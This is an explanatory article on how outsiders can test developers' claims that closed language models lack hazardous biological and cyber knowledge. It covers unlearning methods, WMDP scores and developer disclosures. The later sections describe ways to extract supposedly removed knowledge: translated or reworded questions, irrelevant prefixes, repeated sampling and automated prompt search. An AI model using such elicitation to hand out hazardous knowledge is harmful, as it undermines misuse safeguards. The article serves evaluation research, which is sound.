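# Testing closed-model unlearning and knowledge-removal claims through sampling and fine-tuning APIs

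## What does removing knowledge from a model mean, and what can an outsider do to check it?

A removal claim is an AI developer's statement that a language model lacks some body of knowledge, or that the developer took steps to remove that knowledge or keep it out. The knowledge is usually hazardous, such as knowledge about biological weapons or attacks on computer systems. Many of these models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the model itself secret on its own servers and everyone else uses it through an API, an interface that takes requests and returns answers. To check a removal claim about a closed model, an outsider can use sampling, which means sending prompts and collecting the responses. If the developer sells hosted fine-tuning, the outsider can also pay it to train the model further on examples the outsider chooses, while the model stays on the developer's servers.

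### Weights, activations and training

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its weights, usually billions of numbers, determine how it turns a prompt into a prediction. As a prompt passes through the network's layers, each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations. These last only as long as the request, while the weights stay the same between requests. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The software converts these scores into probabilities and picks a token, often at random in proportion to its probability.

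The weights get their values in pretraining. The developer runs the network over a large collection of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicted the next token. A date or laboratory method that recurs in the text ends up as small adjustments across many weights, so nobody can simply look it up and delete it.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that uses fewer resources by training a small add-on instead. Where a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₀, LoRA leaves W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially gives the same outputs as the original. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the add-on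 took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model. A provider can therefore keep one copy of the model and a small file for each customer. This matters to a tester because the original weights, and whatever they hold, are still there under the add-on.

An ordinary API user sees none of this machinery, only text and, from some services, the probabilities of its tokens. The provider may also have added its own instructions before the prompt or filtered the answer, so the text can reflect more than the model itself.

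### Five ways to make knowledge unavailable

Knowledge is removed, in the strict sense, when the weights no longer contain the information, so no procedure can recover it from them. It is suppressed when the information is still in the weights but the model, or the service around it, does not normally output it.

Refusal training aims to suppress knowledge by fine-tuning the model on examples that politely decline hazardous requests. Input and output filters also aim at suppression, but they are separate programs that leave the model's weights unchanged. They read the request before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user, and block what they classify as dangerous. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that both methods leave the underlying capability intact. Some techniques called unlearning are also forms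 of suppression. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe methods that rewrite the user's prompt or alter the model's output token scores while leaving the original network in place. A developer who claims "unlearning" could therefore mean either suppression or removal.

Post-hoc unlearning, in the usual sense, changes the weights. The developer trains a finished model to lose the knowledge in a forget set and keep the knowledge represented by a retain set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal result as a model that behaves as if the developer had trained it from scratch without the forget set. Retraining from scratch costs too much, so researchers use approximations, three of which recur in the literature.

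- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set, adjusting the weights to raise the prediction loss there. The loss has no ceiling, and Zhang and colleagues found that general ability soon dropped to zero and the output turned to gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO), their repair, minimises (2/β)·log(1 + (π/π₀)^β) averaged over the forget set, where π is the probability the model now gives the unwanted answer, π₀ the probability it gave originally, and β a positive constant. The push on each example fades as π falls, so answers that the model has already stopped giving no longer drag the weights away from where they were.
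- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, proposed, works on activations: on hazardous text it drives those of one chosen layer towards a fixed random direction and enlarges them, so that later layers can make little of them. A second term in the loss holds the activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

Unlearning methods aim to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Li and colleagues argued that this makes the model safer than one that merely refuses, because a user who gets past the refusals won't find the knowledge. It is much less clear whether the methods achieve this. RMU gives some reason for doubt because in practice it updates only three layers, leaving whatever the other layers contributed to the hazardous knowledge unchanged. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) concluded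 from experiments that current methods of this kind suppress a model's outputs without making it robustly forget.

Pretraining data filtering acts earlier, by leaving hazardous documents out of the training text so that the model never learns from them. In the pipeline that *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes, a blocklist first flags suspect documents, and a trained classifier then determines which of those to drop. The blocklist takes little compute, which matters because pretraining collections run to hundreds of millions of documents. Filtering is meant to remove knowledge, or more exactly to keep the model from ever acquiring it. But filters miss some hazardous documents, and anyone with the right texts and permission to fine-tune can still teach the model the subject later.

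Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, studied that later learning, using medical text as a stand-in for hazardous material. In addition to filtering, they ran gradient ascent during pretraining. With both methods, their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did with filtering alone. Slower learning is useful in a safeguard, but it is different from removal, because two models can both lack a piece of knowledge and differ greatly in how fast they learn it.

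Developers can also try to remove knowledge by using removable modules. During pretraining, the developer steers the chosen knowledge into a designated set of weights, then zeroes those weights or switches them off afterwards. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) and the work of Roland and colleagues use this approach.

### A formal definition of removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave removal an exact meaning. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, and let Y be the answer, treated as a random variable. Let θ be the weights after ordinary training, which depend on Y because the training text contains it, and let U be the unlearning procedure. Then U has fully removed the information if and only if

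I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

The symbol I stands for the mutual information between two quantities, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, measured here in bits. It is zero exactly when the two are independent.

Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, which was 1948. Suppose a coin toss had decided between 1948 and 1949, giving two possible worlds, each with encyclopedias that report its own date. A developer in each world trains a model and applies the unlearning procedure U. A stranger is given the weights from one world without being told which. If the weights are from before unlearning, they carry close to one bit of information about the date, and the stranger can find it by asking the model. If the removal was complete, the stranger can only guess at chance. The two sets of weights can still differ after removal, because training is partly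 random, but none of the differences may depend on the date.

This holds whatever the stranger does with the weights, by the data-processing inequality from information theory. For any procedure f, whether prompting, further training or dissection, I(f(U(θ)); Y) ≤ I(U(θ); Y), so if the right-hand side is zero, the left is too. This assumes only that the procedure does not itself supply the answer. A stranger who fine-tunes the model on a history of the WHO will get the right date but learn nothing about what the weights held before.

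A model can stop giving the right answer and still not meet the definition. If it replies "I don't know" in both worlds after unlearning, its replies carry no information about the date, but its weights may still carry all of it. If unlearning has only trained the model to avoid the right answer, it gives 1949 in the world of 1948 and 1948 in the other. It then scores zero on the question, but its replies contain the whole bit, because the stranger can take the opposite of each answer. A model meets the definition only if it has to guess, so that it is right half the time.

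The definition requires that nobody could guess the answer, because general knowledge narrows most questions down. Anyone who knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and the developer wants the model to keep that sort of knowledge. This condition also limits what the definition can cover. Deeb and Roger concede that their approach does not extend to skills such as coding, which do not break up into independent facts. A claim that a model cannot help anyone develop a weapon is therefore broader than the definition covers. The definition may also be stricter than safety requires, because information that nobody can get at in practice does little harm. Deeb and Roger reply that difficulty of access is hard to measure and that people tend to overestimate it.

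Refusal training and filters fail this definition by design. Data filtering meets it if the filter caught every document that bears on the answer, but a single missed page can undo that if the model memorises it. Whether post-hoc unlearning meets it has to be tested. Nobody can calculate I(U(θ); Y) directly, because that would mean rerunning history with a different date, so Deeb and Roger estimated it through retraining experiments, which recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy.

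### What an outsider can reach

The definition concerns the weights, which an outside tester of a closed model does not have. Testers' access varies a good deal, and each higher level allows tests that are impossible at the level below.

| Access | What the tester receives | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Answers to prompts, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Questions in any number and wording |
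| Token probabilities | The probability of tokens in the answer | A view of answers that the model leans towards but does not give |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Use of a version trained on the tester's examples, still on the provider's servers | Relearning tests, which measure whether supposedly removed knowledge returns |
| Activations | The intermediate numbers for a given prompt | A search for internal traces of an answer |
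| Weights | The model itself | Any test at all, with no service in between |

Token probabilities give a tester information that the model's top choice alone does not. On a four-choice question, a tester who collects only the top choice sees "B" whether the model assigns 97% to B or 41% to B and 40% to A. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a tester with text alone cannot efficiently cover the vast space of possible prompts, so the result depends on which prompts the tester tries.

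The literature usually classifies access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but papers differ on where fine-tuning belongs. Charnock and colleagues define "grey-box" access as including log-probabilities, fine-tuning on custom data and a limited view of activations, placing it between "black-box" querying and full "white-box" access to the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom fine-tuning in a separate "outside-the-box" category, with training data and company documents. An evaluator who reports "grey-box access" may or may not have been able to run a relearning test, so it is safer to specify what access the evaluator received.

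Special arrangements can also make black-box access, the lowest level, more informative. Charnock and colleagues still count access as black-box when a developer lets evaluators query a version that wasn't trained to refuse, or switches off the filters. These evaluators still see only text, but they can rule out refusals or filters as explanations for a missing answer. If the claim rests on filtering the training data, the developer can also share its estimate of how much hazardous text got past the filter, which evaluators couldn't learn by prompting the model. Outsiders rarely get this much. *Frontier AI Auditing* found in January 2026 that third parties were often limited to black-box access through an API, and had even that at the developer's discretion.

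### WMDP and MMLU

Most published evidence about unlearning hazardous knowledge comes from two multiple-choice tests. One of them, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), measures the knowledge that should be gone. Its published version has 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, so random guessing scores 25%. It uses proxy questions because publishing truly dangerous ones would itself be dangerous. Li and colleagues had experts write questions about knowledge that is closely related to hazardous knowledge or leads up to it, and removed those that reviewers flagged as sensitive. They kept 122 of the rejected biosecurity questions as a private set. The two models they tested on this set scored about the same as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that WMDP scores track hazardous knowledge.

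Evaluators usually test the knowledge that should remain with MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and guessing again scores 25%. In both tests, the evaluator compares the model's scores for the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest-scoring letter as its answer. The tests therefore take little compute, and their results are easy to compare between laboratories.

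Li and colleagues tested RMU on Zephyr-7B, a small model with public weights. Accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biosecurity questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions, while MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. An older method, LLMU, did worse on both measures, leaving biosecurity accuracy at 59.5% and lowering MMLU to 44.7%.

A WMDP score near chance, with MMLU intact, became the usual sign of successful unlearning, but it does not show that the knowledge is gone from the weights. A model with no knowledge of a subject has to guess, which gives a score of 25%, and the intact MMLU score rules out general damage to the model as the cause. The measure also fitted the threat Li and colleagues considered, an API user who sees only output tokens and their scores. They inferred that a model with a low WMDP score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious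 use. However, a model can also score 25% if its weights hold the answers but its training keeps them from reaching the output.

The scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. The biosecurity part has more than a thousand questions, so pure guessing would almost always score within three points of 25%, and 31.2% is well outside that range. Some of the excess may come from ruling out implausible options and some from leftover knowledge, but the score alone doesn't show how much comes from each. The MMLU average hides damage. Zephyr-7B kept its performance in college biology after unlearning but lost much of it in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set. If all 57 subjects counted equally, a fall of 28 points in each of those two would lower the average by only about one point.

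WMDP and MMLU are still used together. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) argues for a new unlearning method by reporting lower accuracy than RMU on WMDP and slightly higher accuracy on MMLU.

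## What have developers of closed models claimed?

Developers of closed models have mostly claimed that they filtered hazardous text out of the training data, which is a weaker claim than saying that a model lacks hazardous knowledge. In 2024, OpenAI made a specific claim about filtering for GPT-4o, but it has described its later filtering in vaguer terms. Anthropic now treats its recent models as able to help someone make known weapons.

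### Step, score and absence claims

A developer who writes "we filtered the training data" is making a step claim, which is a claim only about what the developer did. Contradicting it would require evidence about the developer's work, such as records showing that the filter never ran or skipped part of the data. Correct answers to hazardous questions don't contradict it, because a filter can run exactly as described and still miss documents. An outsider with an API can therefore show that the model still has the knowledge, but not that the developer never filtered the data.

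In a score claim, a developer reports a test result, for example that accuracy fell after filtering or that a model stayed below a danger threshold. A clearly different result on the same test under the same conditions would contradict the claim. Outsiders can seldom check a claim that a score fell, because the comparison requires two models and the developer normally offers customers only one. If the model answers other questions well, that doesn't contradict the claim, though it may show that the test was too narrow.

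An absence claim is a claim that the knowledge is not in the model. Only this kind of claim amounts to removal in the strict sense. A single fact can refute it if the model states the fact reliably, could not have guessed or deduced it, and did not get it from the tester or a search tool. A developer can soften the claim by saying that the model lacks "significant" knowledge, but then someone has to decide how much is significant. They will probably use a test score, which turns the absence claim into a score claim.

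### OpenAI's statements

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its training, tests and safeguards. In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI wrote that it screens its training data with classifiers and removes text that might lead to harmful output or spread dangerous information. It named CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) material as one of the targets. It claimed little for the result, calling such filters "an additional layer of defense" and explaining that most effective mitigation happens after pretraining, because filtering alone cannot deal with harms that depend on context. OpenAI did not say how many documents the filters removed or missed.

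A year later, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) described filtering the training data for these two open-weight models with GPT-4o's CBRN filters, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge." This supports the earlier claim a little, since OpenAI evidently had a filter it could reuse. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets to about half their usual weight in training, which reduces a model's exposure to the subject but does not eliminate it.

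OpenAI also made a score claim about gpt-oss. Its staff fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, and an internal advisory group concluded that it still did not reach the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability or for cyber capability. Because the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can try to disprove this by fine-tuning the model past that threshold. Outsiders could try the same with a closed OpenAI model only through the company's fine-tuning service.

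OpenAI's descriptions of later closed models are less specific:

- For GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that it uses classifiers "to help prevent the use of harmful or sensitive content", and gave sexual content involving minors as its example.
- For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the same example but changed the wording to "help prevent or reduce".
- For GPT-6 Astra, the data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a filtering pipeline, and the only purpose it specifies is to reduce personal information.

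OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a longer account of the same model's data, describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". It covers copyright, personal information and illegal content, but does not mention weapons or CBRN. OpenAI may have stopped using the GPT-4o filters, or it may still use them and count them under "safety". Either way, these descriptions of GPT-6 Astra's data contain no claim about weapons knowledge that an outsider could test.

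### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic (2026) is similarly general in its summaries of Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which it released in September and October. It reports "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", without saying which subjects the classifiers looked for. It also treats all three models as having reached CB-1, its threshold for models that could substantially help someone with only basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, which is close to the opposite of an absence claim. Anthropic relies on safeguards such as automated filters around the model to block that help.

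Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes "considerable safety filtering of our pre-training data" for a model with public weights. The filtering was meant to make harmful output less likely, and the policies listed in the report cover instruction in harmful activities. *Beyond Data Filtering* counts Meta among the developers that filter pretraining data, citing the 2025 announcement of Llama 4, another model with public weights. These statements are too general to show what information about weapons either company's closed models contain.

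### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Anthropic published a much more informative result in August 2025, though for experimental models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed CBRN text from a pretraining dataset and trained models from scratch on the rest.

They first compared several ways of recognising harmful documents, from a list of suspicious names to a large model following written instructions. They had no labelled documents to test these on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. It answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU to produce harmless documents, and a version without refusal training answered WMDP questions to produce harmful ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the best classifier, with an F1 of 0.96. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and drops when a classifier misses harmful documents or flags harmless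 ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole collection, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model, which scored 0.94.

Chen and colleagues then trained pairs of models, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data, drawing on a larger pool so that both saw the same number of examples. At the filter setting they chose, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of harmless capabilities. Random guessing scores 25%, so filtering reduced the margin above chance from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% relative reduction they report.

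This is a clear and modest claim about scores. The filtered model kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's above-chance performance, so the experiment would not support a claim that the knowledge is absent, even for the models tested. The unfiltered model was also weak, which makes it hard to predict how the same filter would affect a model that would otherwise know much more about hazardous subjects.

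A classifier's test score is poor evidence about the model. Chen and colleagues found that adding the large classifier to the small one in a two-step filter slightly raised performance on the hazardous questions, even though the large classifier had done best on the synthetic documents. They suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones. They did not measure how much of the lost capability fine-tuning could restore, leaving that to future work.

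### Why Anthropic judged filtering a poor fit

Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, later explained on X why the company did not choose filtering as its defence against chemical and biological weapons. Wei granted that people can extract little about a dangerous subject from a model with little knowledge of it, even if they steal its weights.

Filtering out only material directly about these weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results, and Wei expected that an effective version would remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models use tools to do their own research, because they can look up what was filtered out. Anthropic also tried filtering data of that kind but did not get enough assurance from it. The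 company preferred classifiers that screen requests and answers, which it can update when someone finds a way around them.

The small effect of narrow filtering is consistent with the published experiment. The rest of Wei's account is harder to assess, because Wei gave no scores, model sizes or description of the filters, and said that more research might have produced better results. A better filter might separate weapons knowledge from ordinary biology more cleanly. The point about tools would hold even for a perfect filter, but it concerns what a model can look up rather than what its weights contain. A model with a search engine could help with a weapon even if it were true that its weights lacked the relevant knowledge.

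Wei's argument about the drawbacks of removal also depends on everyone getting the same model. If a developer could give biologists one version and the general public another, removing a broad range of biology from the public version would have much smaller drawbacks. But training two frontier models would be very expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to produce both versions from one training run.

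### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes selective gradient masking, a method for training a model to store a chosen subject in a small part of its weights. The main experiment used a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove.

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for biology. In the experiment this was one of 32 attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and 64 of 4,096 hidden units, which process each position.
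2. When the model trains on an article labelled as biology, the whole network makes the prediction, but the software discards every weight adjustment outside the reserved part.
3. On some of the other articles, the software sets the reserved part to zero, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
4. On the remaining articles, which carry no label, the whole network trains as usual.
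5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

Some of the unlabelled articles contain biology that the labelling missed. An ordinary filter would leave that text in, and the model would learn from it. With this method, once the reserved part of the model has specialised in biology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled biology.

The researchers measured this effect in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Filters need some tolerance for error. The researchers note that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but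 that most of what it flagged was harmless.

To check whether knowledge of biology had been removed from the Wikipedia model or only suppressed, the researchers fine-tuned it on a mixture of biology and other text until it matched a model trained on everything. This took 350 steps, or about 92 million tokens of biology. A model trained without biology or the neighbouring sciences also took 350 steps, while a model unlearned with RMU took 50. The removal method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5 or 6%.

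These models are tiny by current standards and too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, so the researchers measured only how well the models predicted biology text. A model can get worse at predicting such text and still retain particular dangerous facts.

### GRAM

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, extend the idea to several subjects that a developer can switch on and off separately. Roland and colleagues published the method in July 2026. In their main experiment, they trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens from each of four specialised subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code.

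Every layer has a large core and four small modules, one for each subject. When the model reads virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Training on that text always updates the module, but updates the core only with a probability that the developer sets. On general text, the core trains every time, occasionally with a random module switched on, so that it works well with or without a module. After training, the developer can switch each module on or off, which gives 16 combinations from one run.

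Roland and colleagues tested five of these combinations, the core alone and the core with each single module, against five models trained on correspondingly filtered data. They scored each model by the fraction of training after which a model trained on all the data reached the same prediction loss. A score of 1 means the model is as good as the fully trained one, and 0.6 means it is only as good as that one was 60% of the way through training. Even a model that never saw a subject scores well above zero on it, because general knowledge of language helps it predict any text. In a preliminary experiment on children's stories, a model that had never seen stories about deadlines scored 0.65 on them, and GRAM with the deadlines module off scored 0.61.

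GRAM's results were also close to filtering's on the four specialised subjects, and it took a fifth as much training as five filtered models. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of a removed subject restored little knowledge of it with either GRAM or filtering, but mostly reversed the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method. When half the training data had no labels, GRAM did better than filtering, scoring 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering.

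The team repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. On the removed subjects, larger models fell further behind full models of the same size. This is encouraging, but Roland and colleagues caution that in absolute terms the larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones. They also don't know how GRAM interacts with the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They concede that clean separation may be impossible where a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, so much of Wei's objection still stands.

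GRAM does not guarantee removal in the strict sense either. In the 800-million-weight model, specialised text had a 50% chance of updating the core, so the core learned directly from about half of the virology batches. Deleting the virology module leaves those updates in place. The fine-tuning results suggest that they contain little usable virology, but the formal definition requires that they contain none.

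No developer has made a removal claim about a product on this basis. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that GRAM has not been applied to any production model and that the company is "not sure it ever will be".

### What a switchable module would do to a removal claim

Closed models already come in different versions, but these can differ only in their safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of several variants of one OpenAI model, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards. All the variants had the same underlying checkpoint (a saved set of weights), and SecureBio found the model highly capable on its biology benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for a life-sciences model, but a developer can restrict access to any model,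 so restricted access doesn't imply a difference in knowledge.

With GRAM, a model's knowledge could differ between customers. A developer could serve the model to the public with the virology module off and to a vetted laboratory with it on. The claim "This model lacks advanced virology" would then be roughly true of the public version and false of the laboratory's, although both would have the same name. Test results from one version would not confirm or contradict a claim about the other. The developer could also change the setting between two tests without telling anyone. A testable claim would therefore have to specify the model, its configuration and the date.

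Whether this counts as removal or suppression depends on which weights are included. The active weights may contain almost nothing about virology even though the full set on the developer's servers still contains all of it. Roland and colleagues restored a removed capability to its normal level just by turning its module back up. Someone who steals the copy that serves the public doesn't get the module if the developer has deleted it from that copy. But if the server only skips the module for certain accounts, a mistake in the account settings could bring the knowledge back. An API user would see no difference between the deleted module and the skipped one.

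Hosted fine-tuning would raise the same problem. A provider could fine-tune the core alone or the core with a module switched on, and virology knowledge would presumably return much faster with the module on. Unless the provider disclosed which it had fine-tuned, a tester could mistake an active module for a failed removal.

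## What can reworded, translated and repeated questions reveal?

An outsider who can only send prompts can catch a failed removal by asking for the same fact in different ways. Researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned facts by rewording questions, translating them, adding irrelevant text, using a second model to search for better prompts, and repeating the same question many times. But the recovery rates they report often include guesses and scoring errors, and nearly all come from small open models that the researchers unlearned themselves.

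### Why another form of the question can work

Post-hoc unlearning adjusts the weights using a limited set of examples, so it may not block every other way of eliciting the same fact. Suppose a developer trains a model not to give "1948" when completing an English sentence about the founding of the World Health Organization. A question in Hindi about the organisation's anniversary produces different activations, which may still lead to the right date.

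Irrelevant text can work for a similar reason. If unlearning has taught the model to scramble its activations when a passage looks hazardous, unrelated text around the question may weaken that response. Several answered questions on a harmless subject can also help, because the model tends to continue the pattern and answer the next question.

Repeated sampling means asking the same question many times and relying on chance to vary the answers. If unlearning has moved the right answer from the most likely response to the fifth most likely, it will still come up occasionally.

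### The first tests

*Who's Harry Potter?* (2023) describes one of the first attempts to unlearn a whole subject. Given a sentence to complete about Harry's two best friends, the model named Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger before unlearning and "a talking cat and a dragon" afterwards.

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) put that model through harder tests, including translated questions, prompts that called it an expert on the books, and prompts that began with a summary of the series. These tests still extracted some of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. The scoring gave full marks only for details that were unique to the books and absent from the prompt. This rule matters because a model can repeat names such as Ron and Hermione from a prompt without having any knowledge of the books.

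Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, applied the approach to hazardous knowledge. They used Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models, and unlearned them with RMU or the older LLMU. They then translated the questions, rewrote them as poems, replaced technical terms with common words, or put five answered questions from another subject first. These are their scores on the biosecurity part of WMDP:

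| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Best result from any rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 25.4% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| Llama, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 37.4% |
| Llama, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 21.3% |

Random guessing scores 25%, so most of these recoveries bring the model only back to about chance. The largest relative increase Doshi and Stickland report, 1,750%, is from 1.0% to 17.8% on cybersecurity questions. An unlearned model can score below chance because it often produces nonsense instead of choosing an option.

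Their figures for accuracy on answered questions help to separate the two effects. Zephyr with RMU answered about 37% of the original questions and got 39% of those right. In Hindi, it answered about 91% and got 32% of those right. Translation mostly got the model to answer more often, with little sign that it recovered any knowledge. The 32% is close to the 31.2% that Li and colleagues got from the same model with a test that forces an answer.

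LLMU much more clearly failed to remove the knowledge from Llama. The model answered only about 5% of the original questions, but got 59% of those right. In Hindi, it answered about 77% and got 49% right, nearly twice what guessing would give. Luck can't explain that result on more than a thousand questions, even though Doshi and Stickland picked the best of many rewordings.

### Translations, descriptions and answer formats

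Translation is easier to study with made-up facts. TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, make it unlearn some of them, and compare it with a reference model fine-tuned only on the others. A standard measure, forget quality, comes from a statistical test of whether the two models differ in how they rate right and wrong answers. A high value means the test found no clear difference.

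Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, used a version of TOFU in five languages, with Hindi and Chinese in both their own scripts and Latin letters. After unlearning in English, a Llama 3 model passed the forget-quality test in English, Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi, but failed in Hindi script. When they unlearned in Hindi instead, the forgetting did not carry over consistently to the other languages.

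Poor translation is an unlikely explanation, since fluent reviewers approved 96.5% of a sample of the Hindi items. Lizzo and Heck found that the weights involved in these facts overlap heavily between languages, but each language also has a small set of its own. Removing the shared weights caused forgetting in every language, while removing one language's own weights mainly affected that language.

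Failing this test shows only that the model differs detectably from one that never learned the facts, which is weaker evidence that the knowledge remains than a correct answer in Hindi. General damage may contribute to failures, because the models also tended to lose more of their other abilities in native scripts. An outsider could translate the questions for a closed model but could not run this comparison, because it needs a reference model.

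Questions can also leave out the person's name. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) described a real person by one fact and asked which of several other facts was true of the same person. They tested unlearning on questions that Qwen3-8B, an open model, had answered perfectly. After unlearning with NPO, its answers to direct questions matched the correct ones much less closely, but it still got 64.9% of the indirect questions right. It also wrote out the supposedly forgotten name in its reasoning in 92% of cases. A sanity-check score fell from 100% to 75.8%, so general damage to the model could account for much of the drop on the indirect questions.

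Maharjan and Liu gave similar questions to two closed models that had not undergone unlearning, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Removing the name from questions about little-known actors lowered the models' accuracy by 20.6 and 16.7 points. A wrong answer to an indirect question may therefore only mean that the question was hard, though a correct one can expose surviving knowledge.

The answer format can matter as much as the question. In November 2026 Anthropic published a study of 23 unlearned models, which the Chinese outlet 新智元 described in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Some of the models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing, when asked to choose a letter for each of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. 14 of the 23 models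 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. An outsider could repeat this only if the API gave probabilities for text the tester supplies.

No single change to a question works against every unlearning method. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, put irrelevant text in another language before each question and recovered 57.3% accuracy from a model unlearned with ELM. The same change did not work on models unlearned with RMU or with TAR, a method designed to resist tampering. A tester who tried only this change would have found fault with ELM but not with RMU or TAR, although other tests have found faults with both.

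### Automated prompt search

People can think of only so many rewordings, so researchers have had language models write them. In *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), a second model writes 1,500 variants of a question and sends them to the unlearned model. REBEL scores the responses by how much of the correct answer they reveal, keeps the 20 best prompts, and has the second model write variants of those. It tries up to 4,220 prompts per question over five rounds, stopping as soon as one succeeds.

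Rybak and colleagues tested this on 100 WMDP biosecurity questions, using versions of Llama-3-8B to which other researchers had applied unlearning. For comparison, they also sampled up to 1,000 responses without refining the prompt.

| Unlearning method | Original question | 1,000 samples | Prompt search |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDKNLL (training to answer "I don't know") | 32% | 66% | 93% |
| UNDIAL (training on edited token scores) | 26% | 51% | 85% |
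| IDKDPO (training to prefer "I don't know") | 28% | 58% | 69% |
| NPO | 25% | 44% | 60% |
| SimNPO (a simpler form of NPO) | 22% | 26% | 33% |
| GradDiff (gradient ascent plus ordinary training on the retain set) | 21% | 24% | 31% |

The 93% does not measure how much hazardous knowledge survived unlearning, because the search counts a question as recovered once any prompt makes the right letter the most likely of the four. A model with no knowledge of the subject can also change its choice when the wording changes, and thousands of attempts give it many chances to land on the right one. The prompt-writing model also receives the correct answer and the probability of each option, and it is instructed to argue against the leading wrong option. In some of the published examples, the rewriting changes the meaning of the question.

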